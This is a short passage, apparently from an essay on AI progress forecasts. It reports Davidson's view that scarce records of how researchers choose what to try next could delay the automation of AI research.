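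Even if all five steps hold, they don't show that AI will reach the starting point soon. Davidson thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of how a good researcher decides what to try next. If models can't learn this from related tasks, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.
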